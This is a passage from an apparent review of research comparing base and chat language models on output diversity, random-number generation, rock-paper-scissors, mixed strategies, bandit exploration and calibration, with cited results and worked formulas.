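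The chat models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base models'. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, at 1.2 compared with 12, or about 0.3 bits compared with 3.6. Only the chat models received a chat template, which may account for part of the gap.

These figures may also be weak evidence about choices. A chat model that always begins with "Sure" has a very low branching factor at that point, whatever it goes on to recommend. In a bandit game, it could write "I choose machine" with near certainty and then split 60/40 between F and J. Yang and colleagues suspect that much of the effect comes from such opening words, which lead into predictable continuations that the base model already contains. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of a chat model, the branching factor fell too.

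Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and finds that SFT and reward training affect them differently. In a bandit task, the relevant quantity is the entropy of the model's distribution over arms.

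Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on tests of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on short programming problems. They also made the Think models answer without written reasoning, and variety rarely recovered. The main exception was story writing, where it rose slightly. They sampled all the models at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the measured gap may understate the difference at each model's usual settings.

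An earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, often cited as evidence that RLHF reduces variety, compares RLHF with SFT and does not test the base model's variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries. RLHF and SFT did not differ meaningfully on a measure of how often summaries of the same post contradicted each other. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs and RLHF made the answers longer.

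### From ordinary answers to slot machines

None of these studies measured a choice between bandit arms after a history of payouts. The derivation covers only answers that training rewards, and chat training seldom rewards one arm over another. Raters compare essays and explanations, and checkers score maths and code. If no training example favours F over J, the formula does not predict a change in the ratio of their probabilities. Typicality bias does not predict one either, because it depends on people having rated the answers.

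Narrowing learned on ordinary answers would therefore have to carry over to choices between arms. It could do so because the same weights produce every prediction. A model trained on many questions with one right answer might treat "Which machine comes next?" as another such question and name the machine with the higher average reward. Training might also make the model more confident in all its predictions, or bias it toward a particular letter.

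An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving a base model and its chat version the same histories and comparing their odds of choosing F. General sharpening acts like a lower temperature, which raises the odds to a power. A power of 2 would turn splits of 40/60, 60/40 and 80/20 into 31/69, 69/31 and 94/6. A bias toward the letter F would multiply the odds by a constant. A constant of 2.7 would turn the same splits into 64/36, 80/20 and 92/8, and swapping the labels would move the bias to the other action. If the chat model tended to choose the action with the higher average payout, its odds would follow the payouts, even in games where the base model's did not.

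Karouzos and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence on whether narrowing spreads to tasks outside the training. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety in story writing, a task their training did not reward. The Think model's SFT, by contrast, reduced variety on all 15 tasks. SFT is therefore the more likely source of narrowing in a bandit game, at least for Olmo 3. But its SFT data covered many kinds of request, and six of the 15 tasks overlapped noticeably with the post-training data, so narrowing could be much weaker on a task as unfamiliar as a slot-machine transcript.

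## Random numbers and games against an exploiting opponent

Most requests have no exact standard for how varied a model's answers should be, but random numbers and rock-paper-scissors do. A model asked for a random number should make every number equally likely. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who doesn't choose the three moves with equal probability. Narrower output is therefore a disadvantage in both tasks.

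In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) used both tasks to compare the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four chat models built on each. One is Llama-Instruct, from Llama's own developer. The other three follow the open Tulu 3 recipe and stop after SFT, after DPO, or after the final reinforcement learning stage.

### Single random numbers

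West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. An even spread would give each of the eleven numbers about 136 times. The chi-square statistic measures the departure from this:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

A truly random source averages 10 on this formula. A model that answers 7 half the time and spreads the rest evenly scores about 3,000.

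The chat models' divergence was at least roughly ten times the base model's. They all favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The SFT version stayed closest to the base model. The base model also answered 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference. Every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, chose numbers less evenly than its smaller counterpart.

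The narrowing also occurs in other model families. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability of every integer without sampling for 15 matched pairs of base and chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. A 60/40 choice between two options has a distance of 0.10. For numbers from 1 to 30, the chat model was further from even than the base model in all 15 pairs. The distance rose from 0.107 in the base model to 0.623 in the chat model for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.135 to 0.966 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose chat model put over 99.9% of its probability on 17. SmolLM2 had the smallest change, from 0.145 to 0.260.

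Ansari left out one base model, Mistral 7B, which would have looked the most even of all, with a distance of 0.061. However, only 2.7% of its probability fell on valid answers.

Post-training also changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and chat models, which sharpening alone can't do. Such a change can mean little when the base model's probabilities are nearly even, but some shifts were large. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model favored 17, with a probability of 18%. The chat version gave 17 only 0.04% and put 99% on 15.

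*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the base model put no more than 14% on any digit, while the Think model put 69% on 3. The entropy of the choice was 3.27 bits for the base model, close to the maximum of 3.32, and 1.46 bits for the Think model. Gu and colleagues turned off the Think model's written reasoning for this measurement.

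Prompt format could account for part of these gaps. West and Potts gave the base model plain text and the chat models their own templates, and the wording sometimes differed too. Ansari showed the base models two worked examples, with 4 and 9 as the answers, but gave the chat models a template with the reply already begun. The effect has the same direction in so many model families that one template is unlikely to explain it, though its size is less certain.

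### Raising the temperature

West and Potts tested whether a higher temperature would make the random numbers from the 8-billion-parameter chat models as evenly distributed as the base model's. For each chat model, they used the lowest temperature between 1 and 3 at which its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. Every chat model's numbers were still less evenly distributed. West and Potts explain that much of the added entropy went to tokens that were not valid answers.

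This shows that matching total entropy is not enough. The comparison doesn't give the models equal entropy over the eleven numbers, because the matched entropy covers the whole vocabulary. When each number is a single token, a high enough temperature makes the valid answers nearly equally likely, but it also makes them rare.

Gu and colleagues found this trade-off when they let chat models reason before answering. Higher temperatures brought the spread of answers closer to the target, but even at temperatures up to 10 the answers failed statistical tests, and the models often stopped following the answer format. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) also reports that chat models kept favouring the same numbers as the temperature changed, though these numbers varied with the language of the prompt.

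### Even frequencies without randomness

West and Potts also asked the models for ten random numbers in one answer. At 8 billion parameters, the base model's numbers were again the most even, with a chi-square of 13.9, against 52.3 to 129.1 for the chat models. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tulu models' numbers were more even (18.3 to 22.9) than the base model's (29.2), and only Llama-Instruct's were less even (43.6).

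The Tulu models avoided repeating numbers, which evens out the totals without making the choices more random. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for a real random-number generator and both base models, and zero for every chat model.

In a random list of numbers drawn from 11 options, a guess at the tenth number is right one time in 11. If the list never repeats a number, only two options are left by then, so the guess is right half the time. The chat model's totals look better than the base model's, but its next number is easier to predict.

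Chat models that reason before answering fall into similar patterns when they can see their past choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six of them to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six chose one of the letters 49% to 55% of the time, but they switched letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time, while independent choices would switch half the time. When Foster asked for one letter with probability one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, where chance would produce about 12. A bandit transcript also shows a model its past choices, so an even division of plays between two machines could come from the same habit.

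### Playing against an opponent that sees the probabilities

Suppose a model is about to play rock with a probability of 50%, and paper and scissors with 25% each. An opponent who knows this plays paper:

- The model plays rock half the time and loses.
- It plays paper a quarter of the time and ties.
- It plays scissors a quarter of the time and wins.

When rock is the model's favourite move and the opponent plays paper, the model's net score is P(scissors) − P(rock). The model wins 25% of such rounds and loses 50%, a net score of −25 percentage points. Its choice has 1.50 bits of entropy, out of a possible 1.58, so a distribution that looks almost fully random can still lose heavily. Playing each move a third of the time gives a net score of zero against any opponent.

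West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds. The prompt named the game, listed the earlier rounds and asked for the next move. The opponent was a program that summed the model's next-token probabilities for each move and countered the most likely one. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely place. A model that hid at random would score 71.4, which corresponds to seven hiding places (6/7 − 1/7).

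The table gives the net scores, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
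| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, but it did not play randomly. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the seeker found the base model in 24.5% of rounds and Llama-Instruct in 69%, compared with 14.3% for uniform random play.

In the Tulu models, both SFT and DPO lowered the scores. SFT caused the larger drop in hide-and-seek (45 to 52 points), and DPO caused the larger drop in rock-paper-scissors (10 to 13 points). The final reinforcement-learning stage changed no score by more than about 5 points. Reinforcement learning also had a smaller effect than the earlier stages in the Olmo 3 results on varied answers.

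DPO may make models more predictable partly because of what people like. West and Potts asked human judges to compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. The judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences had correlations of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on preferences like these would do little to reward unpredictability, although four topics are a small sample.

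West and Potts measured determinism, the probability of a model's most likely move, to see when the chat models became predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, determinism ranges from 1/3 for uniform play to 1. The base models were usually near 0.5 and never went very high, while the larger Llama-Instruct came close to 1 in some rounds. Every chat model was more deterministic on average after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were about equally deterministic after wins and losses, and slightly less so after ties.

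West and Potts compare the chat models' pattern to people growing more confident after a good result. But determinism measures only how strongly the model favoured some move, which may not have been the move that had just won. The earlier rounds also differed between wins and losses, so testing whether the win itself makes the difference would require changing only the last result in a fixed transcript.

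### Weaker opponents

An ordinary opponent cannot read a model's token probabilities, so these scores overstate what a real one would gain. The program's estimates were also approximate, and would be least accurate for a model that put little probability on the names of the moves. This could have made the base model look harder to exploit than it was. It was probably not a large problem, because the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49.4% of its rounds, about what one would expect if the program had correctly identified a favourite move with a probability near 0.5.

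An opponent may need only a chat model's past choices to exploit it. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers. The prompt explained that an attacker would adapt and that the model should choose each server with equal probability. They ran the prompt 1,024 times in separate conversations. An attacker who knew only how often the model had inspected each server, and always struck the one it inspected least, would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the model. The same attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random patrol. Gu and colleagues did not test base models in this game, so the results do not show where the weakness came from.

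### Reasoning about the right mixture

A mixed strategy gives each move a probability, and a model may work out the right strategy without following it. Foster studied this in a game where one player, Row, picks Top or Bottom and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, in multiples of a basic prize. These are equal only when p is 1/2. At any other value, Column can profit by always choosing the better side, so Row should play Top half the time, however large Row's own prize for Top is.

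Foster's six reasoning chat models did not do this. When the prize for matching on Top was eight times the basic one, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People made almost the same mistake in an earlier laboratory experiment, where 96% of them chose Top. Column can exploit such a player by always playing Right, which earns nearly 2 prizes a round instead of 1.5.

Many of the models had worked out the correct answer. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single move. In one, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) also reports that chat models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculate the correct mixture and then fail to carry it out.

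Stating the probabilities didn't solve the problem. Foster told models to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies that followed reasoning. Nemotron 3.5 chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered at once and 46 times when it reasoned first. The models used the probabilities to pick the likelier letter instead of choosing each letter at its stated rate.

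### Producing randomness by calculation

Reasoning can also restore the missing variety if the model uses it to generate randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told chat models to write a random string and calculate their choice from it. For rock-paper-scissors, a model might write "k7Qz". Its characters' ASCII codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which could stand for scissors.

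This can work even if the model favours certain characters, because the biases shrink as the codes add up. Misaki and Akiba prove that if a model draws n characters independently, the distance of the choice from an even three-way split is at most

0.71 × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ),

where dᵢ is the distance from even for the remainder of character i. Suppose each character leaves one remainder 53% of the time and the other two 23% each, so that d is 0.2. Each character then multiplies the bound by 0.4, and after ten characters it is below 0.0001.

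The string method brought choices closer to the requested probabilities in 24 of 25 comparisons across five chat models and five tasks. Misaki and Akiba also had DeepSeek-R1 play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten bots designed to exploit patterns. Its average score was near zero with the string method, lower when it was told to choose randomly, and consistently negative when it chose its own strategy. The bots had access to all past moves but not the model's probabilities. The model had no access to past moves, so it could not alternate between moves based on what it had played before.

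The proof assumes that the characters in the string are independent, but the characters a model writes are not. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single string passes the model's character biases on to the choice, and has the model compare two strings instead. Gu and colleagues found that models asked to invent their own starting number for a random-number algorithm favoured certain numbers. If a model keeps writing the same string, the calculation gives the same move every time, however long the string is. Misaki and Akiba acknowledge that models sometimes use only the first character, and that models under about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong.

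Supplying a random number from outside the model avoids the problem. When Gu and colleagues put a fresh random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters turned it into evenly distributed digits. So the chat models could do the arithmetic but lacked a random starting point. None of these studies ran the same procedures on base models, which would have a more even first guess but might follow the instructions less reliably.

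Foster gave the six chat models a random-number tool and let them decide whether to use it. When the prompt stated the probabilities, their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, where the models had to choose their own strategy, some often didn't use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the two players' positions were symmetrical, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Across all versions of the game, an opponent that had learned the models' habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than it should against four of the six.

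## Exploration in bandit tasks

In a bandit task, varying choices helps only if it leads the player to useful information. Slot machines don't adapt to a player's choices, so the player doesn't need the protection that unpredictable play gives against an opponent who does. Psychologists use a short game called the horizon task to distinguish random from directed exploration.

### The horizon task

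In 2014, Wilson and colleagues designed the task for people. Each game has two slot machines with fixed average payouts. The experimenter chooses the first four plays, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. The number of free choices is the horizon, and the player knows it in advance.

The forced plays control what the player knows. The player sees two payouts from each machine in the equal-information games, and three from one machine and one from the other in the unequal-information games. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because after that the player's preferences affect which machine it knows better.

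The horizon, or the number of free choices in a game, determines whether exploring is worthwhile. A player with one free choice has no reason to explore, so those games provide a baseline. A player that explores deliberately should make its first free choice differently when it has six.

A single game rarely shows why a player made its choice. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, reproduce a game in which machine F paid 51 dollars in its only forced play and machine J paid 39, 40 and 26. F has the higher average and is also the less familiar machine, so a greedy player and a player seeking information would both choose it. Researchers therefore fit a regression to many games:

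log-odds of the choice = b₀ + b₁d + b₂h + b₃(d × h),

where d is the difference between the two machines' average payouts so far, and h is 0 with one free choice left and 1 with six.

In the equal-information games, the regression predicts whether the player chooses J, and d is J's average payout minus F's. The coefficient b₁ measures how closely choices follow the payouts, and b₃ measures random exploration. A negative b₃ means that the player follows the payouts less closely when more choices remain. If b₁ is 0.2 per dollar and b₃ is −0.1, a player facing a 10-dollar gap picks the machine with the lower average 12% of the time with one choice left and 27% of the time with six.

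In the unequal-information games, the regression predicts whether the player chooses the less familiar machine, and d is that machine's average minus the other's. The coefficient b₂ measures directed exploration, and a positive value means the player favours the less familiar machine more when more choices remain. If b₀ is 0 and b₂ is 0.5, a player facing two equal averages picks the less familiar machine 50% of the time with one choice left and 62% with six.

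People show both effects. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed them in pooled data from 1,392 participants.

### GPT-3 on the horizon task

Binz and Schulz gave the task to GPT-3 as text, and it earned more than people did, with an average regret of 2.72 compared with 3.24. In the six-choice games, GPT-3 started with lower regret, but people improved more and finished with about the same regret.

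The regressions showed no sign that GPT-3 took the horizon into account. Neither the coefficient for random exploration (b₃ = −0.02 ± 0.02) nor the one for directed exploration (b₂ = −0.15 ± 0.27) differed significantly from zero. GPT-3 did tend to choose the machine with the higher average payout (b₁ = 0.18 ± 0.01). Binz and Schulz interpret this as a rudimentary form of random exploration, which seems generous, since a positive b₁ shows only that tendency.

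GPT-3 also tended to choose the machine with three earlier observations over the one with a single observation, which is the opposite of directed exploration. Binz and Schulz suggest that next-word prediction is partly responsible, because a phrase that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again.

The GPT-3 model tested was probably not a base model, so this explanation matters less than it would for one. Loya and colleagues identify it as text-davinci-002, which is usually understood to be a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. However, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) list text-davinci-002 in *CogBench* as having had neither fine-tuning nor RLHF, though they warn that their information on some models may be incomplete. The GPT-3 result is therefore poor evidence about either base models or fully trained chat models.

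The result also depended on the prompt. Loya and colleagues repeated the task with text-davinci-002 and two later OpenAI models, varying the wording and the temperature. Under some of these variations, even text-davinci-002's regret fell over the six choices, as it does for people. They conclude that the models can trade off exploration and exploitation much as people do. But falling regret is weaker evidence for this than the regression terms, because even a greedy player can improve as it sees more payouts.

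Hints had a large effect on GPT-3.5. It did better than people when Loya and colleagues told it to work out each machine's average and use that to decide, but worse than random choice when they told it to pick the machine it had seen less often. Trying a machine that looks 10 dollars worse costs 10 dollars on average, and a player with six choices has only five left to earn that back. A model can therefore score well on this task with hardly any exploration.

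### Llama 2 and its chat version

CogBench, a collection of seven psychology experiments for language models, includes the horizon task with Binz and Schulz's prompts. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran it on 35 models at temperature 0, with 100 simulations per model and single-token answers. They scaled the scores so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

Of the seven models discussed in detail, all but Google's text-bison earned more than people on the horizon task. Most of the seven explored little, but the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed more random exploration than people did.

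Its base model is also among the seven, so the two form a matched pair. Coda-Forno and colleagues group the base model with those that lacked exploration. They report that the two versions earned similar amounts but differed markedly in random exploration. The paper shows the scores only in charts, without an exact figure for the gap.

The chat version scored higher on random exploration than its base model. This is the opposite of what the simplest suppression hypothesis predicts, under which post-training narrows a model's output and narrower output means less exploration.

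The higher score can't come from sampling noise. The models ran at temperature 0, so their choices differ between simulations only because the prompts differ. The regression includes only the horizon and the gap between the averages, so any other influence on the choice looks like randomness. Such influences could include the order of the plays, the latest payout or the letter on the machine.

A model could get a high score for random exploration without any randomness. For example, it might pick the machine with the best average payout when one round remains, but whichever machine paid out most recently when six remain. Its choices would follow the averages less closely in the longer games, which would raise its score. Llama 2's chat version may have done something similar, or it may have responded to the longer horizon in a more useful way. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

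Choices made at temperature 0 also don't reveal how confident each model was. The result shows that post-training can coincide with more exploration at temperature 0, but not that the chat model's probabilities were more spread out or that it would explore more than the base model if both models sampled at temperature 1.

One pair of models is also weak evidence for a general claim. The 35 models also include base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon-40B and MPT-30B. The appendix charts cover these models, but the paper doesn't discuss how their exploration differs. It includes a statistical test of whether RLHF improves confidence judgements, but no such test for exploration.

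### The missing matched comparisons

CogBench seems to be the only published study that gives regret or exploration scores for both a base model and its chat version on the same bandit. Several other papers come close, or appear to because of how they use the word "base".

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran the horizon task on Llama 3.1 and on Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. They sampled at temperature 1, which would suit a comparison of random exploration. They call the Llama models "base LLMs" in the main text but identify them as the Instruct versions in the supplement. The study therefore compares chat models with Centaur and can't show what chat training changed.

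Centaur's results show that predicting exploratory choices and making them are different abilities. Centaur's training included the horizon task, and it predicted a person's next choice from their earlier ones about as well as a specialised psychological model did. But when it played on its own, the horizon did not affect its choices the way it affects people's, and its share of best choices did not rise over the game as people's does.

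Namazova and colleagues use an example to explain how a model can predict choices well but play badly. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time for a player who rarely switches. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it never switches, even after the payouts of the two machines have reversed. A base model, which learns by predicting text, could likewise be good at predicting a transcript of someone exploring and still explore badly when it has to continue from its own choices.

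The term "base model" is similarly ambiguous in papers that train models on bandit games. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports improvements over the "base model", and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on bandits lowers the regret of a small Gemma 2 model. In these comparisons, the starting point is the model before bandit training, which may already have had other post-training. The results therefore show that training on the task helps, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary chat training.

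### Two ways of failing in longer games

A player who makes only six choices loses little by never finding the best arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used games of 100 rounds or more, in which the losses from this mistake can add up. In their main game, the five-armed one from the opening section, the best arm's payout probability is 0.2 higher than the others'. All three models they tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, were chat models.

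They tested 32 prompt designs, made by combining five two-way choices:

- The task is about pressing buttons or showing advertisements.
- The instructions are neutral or mention the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history is a raw list or a summary with each arm's number of plays and average reward.
- The answer is one arm or a probability for each arm.
- The model answers at once or reasons in writing first.

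All but one of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature failed, in one of two ways. In a suffix failure, the model stops choosing the best arm early on and never returns to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured this by how often a model never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and makes little use of what it has learned. They measured this by multiplying the least-used arm's share of plays by the number of arms, so a value of 1 means perfectly even play.

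The table shows results for GPT-4 at temperature 0 in games of 100 rounds, along with three standard algorithms. In a greedy round, the player chooses an arm with the highest average so far. "UCB" is the rule from the opening section that adds a bonus for unfamiliar arms.

| Player | Best arm never chosen in second half | Evenness | Greedy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
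| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy choice | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, gives probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed as often as a greedy algorithm, even though it chose an arm with the highest average reward so far in only about half the rounds. It played its least-used arm less than once per game on average, so in some games it left at least one arm untried. It often kept playing one arm even when another had a higher average.

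The summary removed one of these problems by giving GPT-4 the averages directly. GPT-4 then chose greedily in 99% of rounds, but it still abandoned the best arm in six games out of ten. When asked for probabilities, it no longer abandoned the best arm, but it spread its plays too evenly and earned much less than the standard algorithms in games of 200 rounds.

The successful prompt used the button story, mentioned the need to balance exploration and exploitation, summarised the history and asked for written reasoning. It also repeated the request for reasoning at the end of the user's message. Without that reminder, the same prompt led to suffix failures in three games out of ten. Such sensitivity to one line makes it hard to call this a general ability to explore.

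These rates are rough because each GPT-4 figure in the table comes from only ten games. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the successful prompt again in 40 games of 200 rounds. GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3% of them (about one game), compared with 12% (about five games) when it got the raw history instead of the summary. With counts this small, the benefit of the summary is likely but not certain.

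Most of these failures would have been hard to detect from total reward alone. After 100 rounds, GPT-4's median reward was higher with the basic prompt than with the successful one, even though half the games with the basic prompt had suffix failures. In some of those games, GPT-4 settled on the best arm very early and earned a lot, which offset the games in which it never found that arm. When games ran for 500 rounds, more than 60% of those with the basic prompt had suffix failures, and average reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms.

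GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did much worse. Llama 2's rate of suffix failures was at least as high as that of greedy choice, and sometimes far higher. In CogBench, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model showed more random exploration than people did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models differ in size, and a model whose choices depend only loosely on the payouts can score high on random exploration and still miss the best arm for 50 rounds.

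*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested several language models on bandits with three and five arms. Explicit instructions to explore improved performance. Without them, the models often committed early to a worse arm.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for single decisions, using fixed histories of 30 rounds. This is close to the method a matched comparison of a base model and its chat version would need, but the results depended heavily on which player had produced the history. Even UCB, a fixed rule, chose the least-played arm in 46% of cases when the earlier plays were random, compared with 9% when the earlier plays were its own. A matched comparison would therefore need histories from several kinds of player, because a difference found with histories from one source might disappear with another.

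### Chat and reasoning models in 2026

A player who can't tell which arm has given the highest rewards so far will do badly however well it explores. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) therefore tested exploration separately from exploitation, which is choosing the best arm given the current data. They found that reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation.

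The simplest exploitation test has five arms and a history that shows every arm's reward in every round. The model only has to name the arm with the highest average reward, which requires no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and small gaps between the arms' average rewards. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, was right every time.

Harris and Slivkins think this partly explains the earlier failures with raw histories, and the explanation fits the table above. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was not greedy even when it stuck to one arm, perhaps because it could not work out the averages. A chat model could likewise have lower regret than a base model because it is better at arithmetic, even if it explores no better.

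The models still did poorly on harder exploitation tasks. In some tests, numbers shown before each round affected each arm's reward, so the model had to learn how rewards depended on those numbers, not just each arm's average. Performance dropped as the tasks grew, and every model did worse than a simple linear regression, even in a task where the true relationship wasn't linear and the regression chose correctly only 70% of the time.

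In Harris and Slivkins' exploration test, unlike the horizon task, the model suggests a short list of options from a very large set, such as films to recommend or titles for a scientific abstract, and a standard bandit algorithm then tries them out. Language models were good at suggesting options because they can use the meaning of the options. The result doesn't show that they can judge when to stop trying new ones.

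That same knowledge can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three chat models on bandits whose three arms paid 75, 50 and 25 on average, and changed only the arms' names. In the simplest version the payouts had no noise, so playing each arm once revealed the best one. Some names were random characters. Others were rank words such as "Highest" or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland", and these matched the payouts in some games and were swapped in others.

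The table gives regret in a farming version of the game as a share of the most a player could lose. UCB's regret was 0.15.

| Arm names | Qwen3 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Rank words, correct | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Rank words, swapped | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Descriptions, correct | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Descriptions, swapped | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

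When the arms had meaningless names, Qwen3 and Gemini did as well as UCB. Olmo explored very little unless the prompt described the task as a bandit problem. Its regret of 0.47 is close to the 0.50 expected from a player who picks an arm at random and never switches. When the arms were named by rank but the names were swapped, Qwen3 and Olmo kept choosing the arm called "Highest", which gave the lowest reward. The swap had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation game with misleading descriptions.

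Following the names on the first play may be reasonable, since names usually carry information and a player who trusts them does better than UCB when they are correct. The models' mistake is that they don't then check the names, when playing each of the other arms once would have exposed the misleading ones and added little regret. Warning the models about the names and telling them to explore usually lowered regret when the names were misleading, but raised it when they were helpful.

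The sign of the payouts also mattered. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every arm's average payout, giving −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, even though the best arm and the gaps between the arms stayed the same. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and set its payout anywhere from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and Olmo were far more likely to switch arms when the payout was below zero, while Gemini showed the effect only in one version of the clothing game. How much a model appears to explore may therefore depend on whether the game uses gains or losses.

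The main experiments had only ten games per condition, so small differences in these figures mean little. The effects of the swapped names on Qwen3 and Olmo are too large to dismiss as noise.

Austin and colleagues attribute both biases to associations that the models learned in pretraining. This is plausible because ordinary text links "highest" with high values and negative numbers with losses. But all three models were instruction-tuned, and post-training may have strengthened the effect by teaching them to take a prompt's wording literally. Researchers could test this by running the same games on Olmo's base model. If it also followed the swapped names, pretraining would be the more likely source.

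## Calibration of choices under uncertainty

A player who knows how uncertain it is can explore while the evidence is thin and stop once it is strong. Calibration research asks whether a model's probabilities carry that information, but the word covers three different comparisons:

- A model answers factual questions, and researchers compare the probabilities it gives its answers with how often they are right.
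- A model states its confidence in words, such as "80% sure", and researchers compare that number with how often it is right.
- A model plays a bandit game, and researchers compare its probability of choosing each arm with the chance, given the results so far, that the arm is the best.

Most of the evidence on base and chat models comes from their answers to questions and the confidence they state, and only the comparison of arm choices is directly about exploration.

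### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over m = 1 to M,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 60 of them and gets 80% of those right, and it is 55% confident on the other 40 and gets half of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

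A model can have a low ECE without learning anything from the payouts. If the better of two arms is equally likely to be in either position, a model that always gives each arm 50% has an ECE of zero. A test of choices in a bandit game therefore has to compare the model's probabilities with the correct ones for each history, not only on average over many games.

### From a belief to a choice

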